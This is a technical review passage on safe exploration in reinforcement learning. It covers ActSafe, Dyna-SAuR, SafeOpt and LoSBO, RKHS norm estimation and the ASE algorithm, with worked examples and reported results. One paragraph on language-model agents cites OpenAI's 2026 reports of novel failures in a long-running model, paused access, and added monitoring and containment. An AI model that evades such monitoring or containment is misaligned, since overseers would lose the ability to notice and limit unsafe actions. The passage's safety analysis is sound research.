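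The first experiments use Gaussian processes and follow the theory closely. The tasks are a pendulum and a cart with a pole attached (CartPole), with ten episodes of exploration. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning. Safety costs were incurred by a version that used the model's predictions without accounting for their uncertainty, and by OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe earned less reward afterwards than either.

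A Gaussian process would be too slow for tasks with camera images, so the agent uses several neural networks instead. It treats disagreement between them as uncertainty, and makes its cost estimates more pessimistic the more they disagree. The proof covers this version only if the networks' error bounds are correct. The agent also needs 200,000 initial steps of experience, during which nobody penalizes unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues say this is under 5% of all the data and compare it to a supervised trial period.

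On Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than three other methods over ten runs of each task. It earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA, but at far lower cost. In three harder tasks, where the agent gets a reward only at the goal, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit once and did much better than an agent that pursued only reward. It also did much better in a CartPole task with a rare reward, where agents that explored at random or pursued only reward learned nothing useful.

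### A network's own estimate in place of a proven bound

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does without the proven error limit altogether. Designers give its method, Dyna-SAuR, a definition of failure and a set of recorded transitions, but don't need to supply a Lipschitz constant, a bound on an RKHS norm or an initial safe set.

The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state, so the networks learn the size of the noise as well as f. The agent treats disagreement between the networks as uncertainty about f, and considers a state-action pair "sufficiently certain" if their measured disagreement is below a threshold. It sets this threshold from the training data using a rule of thumb.

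The agent then trains a safety filter entirely in simulated runs of the learned model. For each state, the filter allows roughly half of the action space. If the main policy proposes an action that isn't allowed, the agent takes the nearest allowed action. On CartPole, where an action is a force between −1 and 1, the filter might allow only forces of at least 0.5, so a proposed force of −0.3 would become 0.5.

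In training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that stays both safe and certain. Entering a failure state or an uncertain region ends the run with a penalty of 100. A smaller penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary. As the agent collects real data under the filter's protection, the certain region grows, and the next version of the filter can be more permissive. A simulated run also stops, without a penalty, when the total disagreement along it exceeds a second threshold. Like the widening tube, this keeps the agent from relying on long predictions.

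Eisele and colleagues allow for unbounded noise, so they aim only for a high probability of safety over a limited horizon, about 100 steps in the experiments. They do not prove that the agent achieves this in the real environment. They acknowledge that safety in the model carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate in the region it labels certain. Seven networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. If a rare slide into a ditch never occurred in the data, for example, all seven may confidently predict a safe arrival.

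They tested the accuracy on CartPole by comparing predictions from the first five models of one training run with the real simulator. The comparison covered two slices through the four-dimensional state space, with 6,561 states per slice and 32 actions in each state. Every state-action pair that the model labelled certain had an error below 0.01, and the region of accurate predictions was considerably larger than the certain one, so the label was cautious. But the test covered only single steps. By the tube formula with L = 1, errors of 0.01 could add up to 1 over 100 steps, and the pole fails at an angle of 0.42 radians. The test makes the approach plausible but falls far short of a safety proof, even for the run they tested.

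The failure counts are still impressive. On the CartPole task, the cart has to reach a goal at 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8, without letting the pole tip past 0.42 radians. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. The other task is Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six action variables, which must not fall over or jump too high. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of three alternatives:

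- PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits expected cost and learns no model;
- DH-RL, which learns a similar filter but does so through direct interaction with the environment;
- Infoprop-Dyna, which learns the same kind of model but has no safety mechanism.

Infoprop-Dyna earned the most reward on both tasks. Dyna-SAuR did best of the safe methods on CartPole and about as well as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker, where its performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues attribute this plateau to the difficulty of expanding the certain region in a high-dimensional space.

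These counts exclude any failures during the collection of the agent's initial data, when there were no safety constraints. The agent began with 30,000 recorded steps for CartPole and 4,000,000 for Walker. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the Walker data amounts to at least 8,000 episodes. A stabilizing controller produced the data, with noise added to its actions and every second action replaced by a random one. The comparison is fair because the other methods received equally many uncounted steps. The data could also come from old logs, and the agent later learned to walk although the recordings contained no walking gait. But someone with a new robot and no logs would have to collect those steps without any protection from the method.

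The results also depend on design choices that no theorem requires. When Eisele and colleagues replaced their compact description of the allowed actions with a more obvious one from earlier work, the agent could not learn a reliable filter. When they removed the extra simulated runs that started from states near earlier failures and from high-reward runs, failures on CartPole increased.

Whether one failure per run is acceptable depends on the failure. It is an excellent result for a cart that someone can set upright again. But assessing a whole-run guarantee requires the number of runs without a failure, and "at most one" failure per run could mean that all ten runs had one.

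## What smoothness assumptions leave out

Dyna-SAuR needs no Lipschitz constant or norm bound, but it has no safety proof for the real environment. The methods that do have proofs need one of these numbers, and the number can be wrong. The function may jump somewhere, in which case no finite number is correct, or it may be smooth but steeper than the designers thought.

### Where the world jumps

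Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety function as an example of why an agent without prior knowledge can't guarantee its own safety. They add that many practical safety functions are regular. This fairly describes the slopes on most hillsides, but not the places where a robot is most likely to have an accident.

The proofs do not hold for a function with a jump, because they assume a bound on the RKHS norm and a jump exceeds every such bound. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), a function that drops by 1 over a distance of 0.1 must have a norm of at least 10. If the same drop occurs over a distance of 0.01, the norm must be at least 100, and this minimum grows without limit as the distance shrinks.

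Careful measurement on the near side of a jump does not help either, and can make the agent more confident that the far side is safe. In the earlier Gaussian process example, a measured score of 2 gave a lower bound of 0.79 half a unit away, so the agent could go there. If there is a cliff edge in between, the agent drives over it. A second measurement of 2, half a unit further back from the edge, raises that lower bound to 0.89.

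How bad this is depends on which function jumps and on whether a different choice of state variables removes the jump.

Contact makes the dynamics discontinuous. Suppose a ball falls towards a hard floor at 2 metres per second, and the model works in steps of a hundredth of a second, so the ball covers 2 centimetres per step. If the ball starts a step 2.1 centimetres above the floor, it is still falling at the end of the step, but if it starts at 1.9 centimetres, it has bounced and may be moving upwards at 1.6 metres per second. The 2-millimetre difference in height changes the next velocity by 3.6 metres per second, and so would any smaller difference if one height were above 2 centimetres and the other below. If the safety rule limits the force of an impact, the safety function is discontinuous too.

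Better state variables only partly solve the problem of the jump in a ball's dynamics when it hits the floor. A variable that records whether the ball is touching the floor splits the dynamics into smooth pieces, but the agent still has to know when the ball switches between them. Engineers can also model the ball as a stiff spring, which turns the jump into a very steep slope. The proofs then apply, but with a smoothness constant so large that the agent can certify hardly anything as safe. This matters for legged robots and robot hands, which constantly make and break contact.

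A change from dry road to ice also makes the dynamics non-smooth if the state contains only the car's position and speed. A car braking from 10 metres per second needs about 6 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 51 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The safety score, such as the distance to a barrier, stays smooth. Adding friction to the state solves much of the problem, because the result of braking varies smoothly for a given friction, so what the agent learns on one wet road carries over to another. But friction still changes abruptly from one place to the next, and a car that measures it only under its own wheels can't detect ice before reaching it. Adding friction to the state works if the car has a sensor that can measure the friction of the road ahead.

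SafeMDP takes the possible moves as given, so a cliff edge appears only in the safety function, as a sudden change in height. A method that learns the dynamics also has to deal with a jump in them, because the command that moved the robot half a metre forward before the edge now drops it to the bottom.

Using the distance to the nearest edge as the safety score removes the problem. Moving one metre can't change this distance by more than one metre, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 is always correct, however steep the cliff is. An agent that keeps the distance above a threshold also never reaches the jump in the dynamics. However, the agent again needs a suitable sensor. A camera or laser scanner may be able to measure the distance to an edge from several metres away, but a tilt sensor can't.

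Software is the worst of these cases. Suppose a script deletes every file older than 30 days. Changing its "greater than" sign to a "less than" sign makes it delete every file newer than 30 days instead. The two scripts differ by one character, so they are close by almost any measure of distance between texts. Yet the dynamics, which determine what files exist afterwards, and the safety function, which scores the loss, both change abruptly from one script to the other. If each script were described by the list of files it would delete, similar scripts would have similar effects. But working out that list requires predicting what the script will do, which is what the agent was supposed to learn.

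Language-model agents that learn to use tools face this problem constantly. Their actions are commands, code and messages, and their transitions are how software and networks respond, so there is no useful measure of distance between a command the agent has tried and one it hasn't. Analogies are another form of similarity, but someone would have to supply them. OpenAI's statements from 2026 describe a different basis for safety. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had led to novel failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored limited access after it had built new tests, improved the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend), added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and given users more visibility and control.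 In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it hardened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Containment limits the damage an unsafe action can do, and monitoring makes it more likely that someone notices. Neither shows that an untried action is safe, and OpenAI learned of the failures it reported in July because the model had already produced them.

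### A constant that is too small, or too large

Even if the safety function is smooth, the assumed limit on how fast it changes may be wrong. In the line-of-cells example, the threshold was 0 and the lower bound at cell 0 was 1.2. The designers believed that the score changes by at most 0.5 per cell, so the agent certified cells 1 and 2. If the true limit is 0.8, the score at cell 2 could be as low as 1.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.4, which is below the threshold.

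The table gives one set of true scores that fits a Lipschitz constant of 0.8. It also gives the lowest scores that the Lipschitz test allows for when it works outwards from cell 0.

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Lowest score allowed for, L = 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Lowest score allowed for, L = 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Lowest score allowed for, L = 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

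With L = 0.5, the agent certifies cell 2 as safe, but cell 2 is unsafe. Measuring at cell 1 first would not have prevented this, because the score falls by exactly 0.5 between cells 0 and 1, the largest drop the designers' constant allows. Even an agent that compared the constant with its data would have found no evidence against it before reaching cell 2.

The failure probability δ allows only for unlucky measurement noise, so it doesn't cover a wrong constant. With a wrong constant, the agent may drive into cell 2 in every run.

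With the correct constant of 0.8, the agent rightly certifies cell 1 and stops there. With L = 1.3, it can't certify even cell 1, and measuring cell 0 again doesn't help because the true score there is only 1.2. With any constant above 1.2, the agent never leaves cell 0. To let it leave without risking cell 2, the designers must choose a constant between 0.8 and 1.2 before anyone has driven on the terrain.

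A reasonable guess at a Lipschitz constant can be far off. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) mention a physical system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a fixed number a at each step. If a is 0.9999, the system settles down, but if a is 1.0001, the distance grows exponentially. From a starting distance of 1, after 100,000 steps the first system is 0.00005 from its resting point and the second is about 22,000 away. Someone who tunes a and scores each setting by the final distance therefore needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 110 million. The one-step dynamics give no sign of this steepness, because each step only multiplies the distance by a number close to 1.

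The RKHS norm is much harder to guess than a Lipschitz constant, which at least has a plain meaning. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. For many kernels, one can think of the norm as a kind of energy that grows when the function oscillates quickly, but an engineer can't use this to decide whether to enter 3 or 300. Nor can the engineer simply choose a very cautious value, because nobody can say what value would be very cautious.

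### How often practice departs from the proofs

Fiedler and colleagues studied SafeOpt, the tuning method that SafeMDP extends. SafeOpt can switch directly between settings, so it can only choose an unsafe one if its safety test wrongly classifies that setting as safe.

The theory determines how many standard deviations, β, SafeOpt has to subtract from its prediction. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of instead used a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, much as in the experiments with SafeMDP and GoOSE. People can find a good value by trial and error when a crash only wastes an afternoon, but not when no failure is acceptable, which is the case SafeOpt is meant for. Its applications include automated deep brain stimulation, in which an unsafe setting could harm a patient.

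Fiedler and colleagues first tested only whether the usual band of two standard deviations contains the true function. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements from each function. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the functions. The measured points covered only a quarter of the interval on which the band had to hold, and some of the failures may have been far from any data.

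They then ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions, again with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 measurements per run. In one version, β was 2. In three others, the algorithm computed β from the theory, using a norm bound that was too low (2.5), correct (10) or twice the true value (20). The last row shows LoSBO, which Fiedler and colleagues propose as a replacement. Performance is the true score of the setting that looks best at the end, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

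| Version | Never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The theoretical β is the norm bound plus a term for the measurement noise, which adds at most about 1 in these experiments. The proof therefore required a β between 10 and about 11, roughly five times the customary value of 2. Whether 2 is enough for a given machine depends on the norm of its safety function, which nobody knows.

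The column for the worst function matters more than the average, because someone tuning one machine faces the same function over and over and can't tell beforehand whether it is the one on which more than a quarter of runs fail. The designers had asked for failures in at most 1% of runs. The version with the low norm bound averages below 1%, but on one function it fails in 13% of runs.

With the correct bound, none of the million runs was unsafe, but almost a third could not start. Doubling the bound, which an engineer might consider ordinary caution, kept more than two thirds from starting. The functions are artificial, and the percentages depend on the norm that Fiedler and colleagues chose for them, so 3.95% is weak evidence of how often a real robot would fail. But the experiments show that a customary setting can fail often even in an easy one-variable problem with the right kernel and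 the correct Lipschitz constant.

Tokmak and colleagues found the same two errors on a function with a true norm of 5. With an assumed norm of 1, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings, and with an assumed norm of 25, it explored too cautiously to find the best setting in the time available. They also had SafeOpt adjust controllers trained in simulation after changing the simulated conditions, for example by adding wind. Unsafe trials, including crashes of a simulated lunar lander, were frequent when the assumed norm was small, while SafeOpt mostly explored too little or stopped early when it was large.

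### Safety without the norm

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. Suppose the agent has measured a score y at a setting x, and the noise is never larger than E. It may then try any setting x′ with

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where h is the threshold. This is SafeMDP's Lipschitz test with y − E as the lower bound. If both L and E are right, the method never makes an unsafe choice, with no failure probability at all. The Gaussian process still decides which of the safe settings to try next. A bad model or a careless β can therefore waste time, but it can't cause an unsafe trial.

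The new assumptions are a known L and a known limit on the noise, which excludes Gaussian noise. Noise within the limit can still cause false alarms. If the true score is 0.05 above the threshold and the noise can reach 0.1, the agent may measure a score below the threshold at a safe setting, and the operators may shut the machine down. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the noise limit if such alarms are a serious problem, and did so in their experiments.

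Because LoSBO assumes L is known, it can make the same error as the agent in the line of cells. If the agent measures a score of 1.3 at cell 0 with noise of at most 0.1, the lower bound is 1.2, as before, and with L = 0.5 the agent again certifies the unsafe cell 2. The experiments don't test an L that is too small. Fiedler and colleagues computed each function's steepest slope on a fine grid and multiplied it by 1.1, which they could do because they had generated the functions themselves. LoSBO's row in the table therefore shows how well the method does when L is nearly exact.

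In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest getting the constant L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This seems reasonable for a quantity like the distance to a wall, where a speed limit gives L. It is less reassuring for a controller setting near the edge of stability. A simulator that replaces hard contact with soft springs may also give a constant that is too small. Estimating L from measurements on the real machine doesn't solve the problem, as the 2024 paper points out, because the agent would have to take those measurements safely before it knows L.

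Fiedler and colleagues note that the same argument works if the Lipschitz rule is replaced by a more general one that limits change by any continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero. This allows some functions that are infinitely steep at a point, but still no jumps. They have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and they suspect that it explores badly on some unusual functions, though they did not encounter any.

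### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm, but try to learn it during the run. At each iteration, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, and behave randomly elsewhere. The functions are built from copies of the kernel, so the algorithm can compute their norms. It discards some of the largest norms as outliers (up to roughly 80 with the settings used in the experiments) and uses the largest remaining one as its bound. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only make the bound more cautious and isn't needed for the proof. As measurements accumulate, they constrain the random functions more, and the bound gets tighter.

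The proof shows that, with 99% confidence in the random draw, the bound is high enough throughout the run with probability at least 90%. After a 1% allowance for measurement noise, the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the guarantee still allows about one run in nine to fail.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the bound was too low twice, while the guarantee would allow about 20 such failures. The algorithm stayed safe and improved the controller in all six simulated environments. On a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep upright, it improved the controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

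This method also computes separate norms for small regions around the points it has measured. A function is often steepest where it is unsafe, and an agent that never goes there doesn't need to allow for that steepness elsewhere. In the two high-dimensional environments, SafeOpt hardly explored because its grid was too coarse, while the local version made progress.

In place of the guess, the proof assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the 1,000 generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed and that nobody has access to the process that produced it, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about what it looks like. If the generator produces mostly gentle functions and the real one has a sharp bend in a region without data, the calculated probability means little. In the version that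 the proof covers, the bound can fall from one iteration to the next but never rise, so later evidence of a rougher function can't correct an early estimate that was too low.

The experiment on 200 functions does not test this weakness, because the experimenters built those functions in much the same way as the algorithm builds its random ones. The pendulum experiment is better evidence because its reward function came from a physical machine, but it covers one machine and one run of 30 iterations.

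Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that a finite set of measurements can in general give only a lower bound on the true function's norm. The agent can compute the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measured points. The true function also passes through them, so its norm is at least that large, but a spike between two points could make it enormous.

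Wenzel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the function is somewhat smoother than RKHS membership requires. The smallest possible norm then approaches the true norm at a regular rate as the points get denser, so one can estimate the true norm by extrapolation. For example, suppose the widest gap between points shrinks from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, and the square of the smallest norm rises from 9 to 17 to 21. The increases are 8 and then 4. If they keep halving, the squares approach 25, so the estimate of the true norm is 5, while the largest norm computed is about 4.6. A second version of the method estimates an upper bound instead of the norm itself.

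The extrapolation depends on the pattern, which may not appear until the points are quite dense. The theory covers kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, but not the squared exponential kernel that Fiedler and colleagues used in their SafeOpt experiments. It also requires noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to visit. Engineers who want to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation can meet these requirements, since they can run the slow one on a computer as often as they like. An agent that learns on a real machine cannot, because its measurements are noisy and some points are unsafe to visit.

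The same method can check for jumps. If the function lies outside the RKHS, the computed norms keep growing as the points get denser instead of levelling off, which Wenzel and colleagues say is easy to detect. For a cliff edge, though, detecting this growth requires measurements from both sides of the edge.

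## Learning random transitions from analogous situations

A smoothness assumption fails at a cliff edge because an agent can't predict the far side from measurements on the near side. The agent could still learn what lies beyond if someone told it about a harmless place with the same dynamics. Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm by Roderick and colleagues, uses this idea. It doesn't require a smooth function, and it handles transitions that are both random and initially unknown.

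The environment has finitely many states and actions. The agent is given the reward R(s, a) of every action in every state, and a negative reward marks an action as dangerous. Immediate dangers are therefore known from the start, and ASE has to learn only about delayed ones.

### The analogy function

The designers supply two pieces of information about any two state-action pairs. The first is a function α that translates outcomes. If action a in state s can lead to s′, then α(s, a, s′, s̃, ã) is the corresponding outcome of action ã in state s̃. The second is a number Δ, which limits how much the two outcome distributions differ after translation:

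Σ_{s′} | T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s, a, s′, s̃, ã)) | ≤ Δ((s, a), (s̃, ã)).

The left-hand side is the L1 distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. If a step succeeds with probability 0.9 in one place and 0.8 in another, and fails in the same way otherwise, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

In the example of the tightrope walker who first practises near the ground, a state consists of the rope he is on and his position x. The function α translates (practice, x′) into (real, x′), and Δ is 0 because each action changes his position in the same way on both ropes. Without the translation, the distance would be 2, because no step on the practice rope lands on the real one.

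### Five assumptions

Let Z_safe be the set of state-action pairs from which some policy gets back to the initial safe set with probability 1 and takes no dangerous action on the way. Roderick and colleagues compare ASE with the best policy that stays inside Z_safe. They make five assumptions:

1. The agent knows an initial safe set Z₀, which is closed and communicating. If it did not know such a set, its first action could be fatal. If the set were not communicating, the agent could get stuck in one part of it before it had practised anything.
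2. Z_safe is communicating. Every pair in it has a way back to Z₀ by definition, so this adds only that the agent can also get there from Z₀. Otherwise, the comparison could include places that no safe agent can reach.
3. Within any communicating set, some policy gets from any state to any other within H_com steps with probability at least 1/2, and H_com grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of states and actions. ASE has to travel between the places where it practises and the places where it applies what it has learned. If travel were too slow, learning could take exponentially long.
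4. The agent knows a number τ > 0 such that every transition has probability 0 or at least τ. Some such number exists in any finite environment, but without knowing it, the agent could never rule out an outcome it has not seen, however many samples it took.
5. Take any safe set Z that contains Z₀, and any action in Z_safe that starts from a state in Z but is not yet in Z. Then there is a way back to Z on which every pair outside Z has a counterpart in Z with Δ ≤ τ/4. If a return route had no such counterparts, the agent might never certify it and could settle for a low reward forever. A walker whose practice rope has no knots, for example, never learns whether he can step over a knot in the real one.

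The safety half of the proof uses only the initial safe set, the minimum probability τ, and correct rewards and analogies. If one of the other assumptions is false, ASE may learn slowly or miss rewards, but it still takes no dangerous action.

Roderick and colleagues illustrate the travel-time assumption with an incorrect example. They imagine a line of cells on which every action moves the agent one cell left or right, each with probability 1/2, and claim that reaching a cell n steps away takes exponential time. A fair random walk that starts at a wall takes n² steps on average. It arrives within 2n² steps with probability at least 1/2, so the example satisfies the assumption.

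The time grows exponentially only if the agent's movement is biased in the wrong direction. If every action moves the agent forward with probability 1/4 and back with probability 3/4, the average time to travel n cells from the wall is (3^(n+1) − 3)/2 − 2n steps, which is 88,552 steps for ten cells and about 5.2 billion for twenty. The correction favours ASE, because the assumption allows for an agent that moves erratically but excludes one that drifts steadily backwards.

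### Certifying an action that the agent has never tried

Suppose the agent has tried a state-action pair n(s, a) times. The observed frequencies of the outcomes give an estimate of their probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ_T, the true distribution is within an L1 distance of

ε̂(s, a) = √( 2[ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ_T] / n(s, a) )

from this estimate, where |S| is the number of states.

For a state-action pair (s, a) it has not tried, the agent finds the tried pair (s̃, ã) that minimizes ε̂(s̃, ã) + Δ((s, a), (s̃, ã)), where ε̂ accounts for sampling error at (s̃, ã) and Δ accounts for the difference between the two pairs. It translates the transition frequencies observed at (s̃, ã) to (s, a) and uses the minimized sum as the width of the new interval.

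If the width is below τ/2, the agent knows exactly which outcomes are possible. For example, if τ is 0.1, the width is below 0.05. An outcome that never appeared in practice has an estimated probability of 0, so its true probability is at most 0.05. Every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, so this one is impossible. An outcome that did appear has a probability of at least 0.1 where the agent practised. The analogy changes that probability by less than 0.05, so the outcome is also possible in the untried situation.

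The agent can now enlarge its safe set. It begins with every pair outside the set that has a non-negative reward and a width below τ/2, and goes through three steps:

- It keeps only the pairs it could reach from the current safe set through other candidates.
- From these, it keeps only the pairs that have some chance of leading back to the safe set.
- It removes any pair with a possible outcome that leaves no action among the remaining candidates or the current safe set, and repeats this check until nothing changes.

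Removing a pair may cut off another pair's way back, so the agent repeats all three steps until the candidates stop changing. It then adds the remaining candidates to the safe set. As in Safe Stochastic Explorer, some chance of getting back at each stage is enough to make return certain, because the set is finite and closed.

Suppose the walker can take careful steps or long steps. On the practice rope, he finds that a careful step either moves him along or leaves him where he is, while a long step either moves him along or leaves him off balance. Once off balance he always falls, but under the practice rope he lands on grass and climbs back up. The agent translates both lists of outcomes to the real rope. Neither step has a negative reward there, so both are candidates. The agent then removes the long step, because a walker who is off balance on the real rope has only dangerous actions left.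 Careful steps in both directions remain, so the agent certifies them before the walker has stepped onto the real rope.

ASE requires a way back partly because of what Roderick and colleagues call safe islands, regions where the agent can stay unharmed but from which it knows no safe way out. If no safe exit exists, even the best policy would have to stay, so by their measure an agent already on the island loses nothing. But if a safe exit exists and the agent has not certified it, the island may have no similar situations to learn from, and the agent could stay forever while a better policy would leave. Telling these cases apart would require checking every possible exit from every island, so ASE avoids both kinds of island.

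### Three policies

ASE enlarges its safe set only where this might help it earn more reward. It takes its planning method from model-based interval estimation (MBIE), an earlier algorithm with no safety constraint. The agent picks the most favourable transition function that its intervals allow and computes the best policy for it, called the goal policy. Z_goal is the set of pairs that the agent would visit under the goal policy if this transition function were the true one.

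If Z_goal lies entirely inside the certified safe set and the agent is in Z_goal, the agent follows the goal policy. If part of Z_goal is not yet certified, the agent follows an exploration policy that takes it where practice would help certify the missing part. If it finishes exploring far from Z_goal, a switching policy brings it back. The exploration and switching policies assign a reward of minus infinity to every pair outside the certified set, so neither ever leaves it.

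To decide what to practise, the agent looks at the uncertified actions of the goal policy that start from certified states. If the interval for such an action is too wide, it practises similar actions inside the safe set. If the interval is narrow enough, the agent looks at the action's possible outcomes and the actions available there, then one move further, and so on, because it also has to certify the way back. If the search finds nothing useful to practise, the agent marks the original action as unsafe and computes a new goal policy. Under the assumption about similar return paths, it never rejects an action in Z_safe this way.

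In the tightrope example, the goal policy would lead the agent across the real rope. If it is unsure about turning around halfway, it goes back to the practice rope and practises turns there. It doesn't practise juggling, even if that would also be safe.

### What the theorem promises

Roderick and colleagues call their standard Safe-PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must never take a dangerous action, and the number of time steps t at which

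V^A(p_t) < V*(p_t) − ε

must be at most a polynomial in the relevant quantities, such as the number of states, 1/ε and 1/τ. Here p_t is the history up to time t, V^A is the algorithm's expected future reward, and V* is that of the best policy inside Z_safe. In the paper's own definition, the inequality points the other way. That would limit the number of good steps, so an agent that learned to behave well forever would fail. The proof has it the right way round, since it shows that V^A is at least V* − ε on all but a limited number of steps.

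The theorem states that ASE meets this standard, with at most

O( H · m · |S| · |A| · (1/(ε(1 − γ))) · ln(1/δ) )

poor steps. In this formula, |A| is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor, and H is a planning horizon of at least the order of H_com log H_com. The agent updates its estimate for each pair over at most m visits, where

m = O( |S|/ε̃² + (1/ε̃²) ln(|S||A|/ε̃) ), with ε̃ = min( τ, ε(1 − γ)², 1/H² ).

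This guarantee covers the whole run, even if the run never ends. As in SafeMDP, chance could make the agent unsafe only if one of the agent's intervals were wrong, and the agent computes only a limited number of intervals.

The bound on poor steps is too high to be useful in practice. With H = 100, ε̃ is at most 0.0001. For 100 states, and taking the unstated constant factor as 1, m then exceeds ten billion visits per pair. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound, and that the bound does not reflect the benefit of exploring only where the goal policy leads.

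### How many samples a list of outcomes needs

Safety itself also takes many samples, because the test on the interval's width is demanding. Say there are 100 states, τ is 0.1, and δ_T is one in a million. With an exact analogy, the width falls below 0.05 after

2(100 ln 2 + 13.8)/0.05² ≈ 66,500

samples of the practised action. If Δ is τ/4, the largest value that the return-path assumption allows, ε̂ has to be below 0.025, which takes about 266,000 samples.

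The safety argument needs only the list of possible outcomes, and a more direct test would get it far more cheaply. An outcome with probability at least 0.1 fails to appear in n samples with probability at most 0.9^n. An action can have at most ten such outcomes, so the chance of missing any of them is at most

10 · 0.9^n,

which falls below one in a million at n = 153. The analogy doesn't have to be exact either. As long as Δ is below τ, both actions have the same possible outcomes, because a probability cannot drop from 0.1 or more to 0 without changing by at least 0.1.

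The paper's interval needs over 400 times as many samples because it estimates all 100 probabilities to within a combined error of 0.05, but the agent only needs to know which of them are zero. The number of samples needed to estimate a probability is proportional to one over the square of the allowed error, while the number needed to see an event of probability τ at least once is roughly proportional to 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, the interval would need about 6.65 million samples and the direct test would need 1,833.

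The interval also has to hold at once for all 2^100 possible groups of states, which accounts for 69 of the 83 in the bracket above. The threshold of τ/2 is stricter than necessary. If the estimate gives no probability to an outcome whose true probability is 0.1, it must put an extra 0.1 on other outcomes, so the L1 error is at least 0.2. A width just under 0.2 would therefore rule out such a miss when the analogy is exact, and that takes about 4,200 samples.

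Some of the extra samples are useful because ASE needs actual probabilities to plan for reward, though not for every action it certifies. Extra samples also give some protection if the designers set τ too high. If they choose 0.1 but the practised action slips with probability 0.01, the direct test would miss the slip 21% of the time, while 66,500 samples would almost certainly reveal it.

If the analogy is inexact, no amount of practice gives this protection. With a Δ of 0.025, the real rope can have an outcome with probability 0.0125 that never occurs on the practice rope. Only a correct τ rules out such an outcome. If τ is wrong, the agent may certify a step as safe when it kills the walker with probability 0.0125.

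### A grid world and a platform game

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two small simulated environments. The first is a grid with a central island of 7 by 7 cells and four islands of 5 by 5 cells around it. A strip of dangerous cells, one cell wide, separates the central island from the others. The agent can move one cell or jump two cells to cross the strip. With probability 0.6, it lands to the left or right of its target. It starts on the central island, knowing which actions there are certain to keep it on the island, and has to reach a goal on one of the others. Two state-action pairs are analogous, with Δ = 0, if they have the same action and their states are at most five cells apart in each direction.

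The second environment is a platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces. A jump has full force on concrete and half force on sand, and on ice either force is equally likely. The agent needs a full-force jump to reach the next platform, and its actions have no effect in the air. A jump from the wrong surface can therefore make a dangerous state unavoidable some steps before the agent reaches it. State-action pairs are analogous if the action is the same and both states are in the air or on the same surface, wherever they are on the map.

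The comparison included three algorithms without safety constraints: MBIE, R-Max (which explores everything) and ε-greedy (which sometimes acts at random). All three used the analogies, and large penalties for dangerous actions ensured that they would eventually learn a safe policy. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each encountered.

| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
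| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe versions | 0 | 0 |

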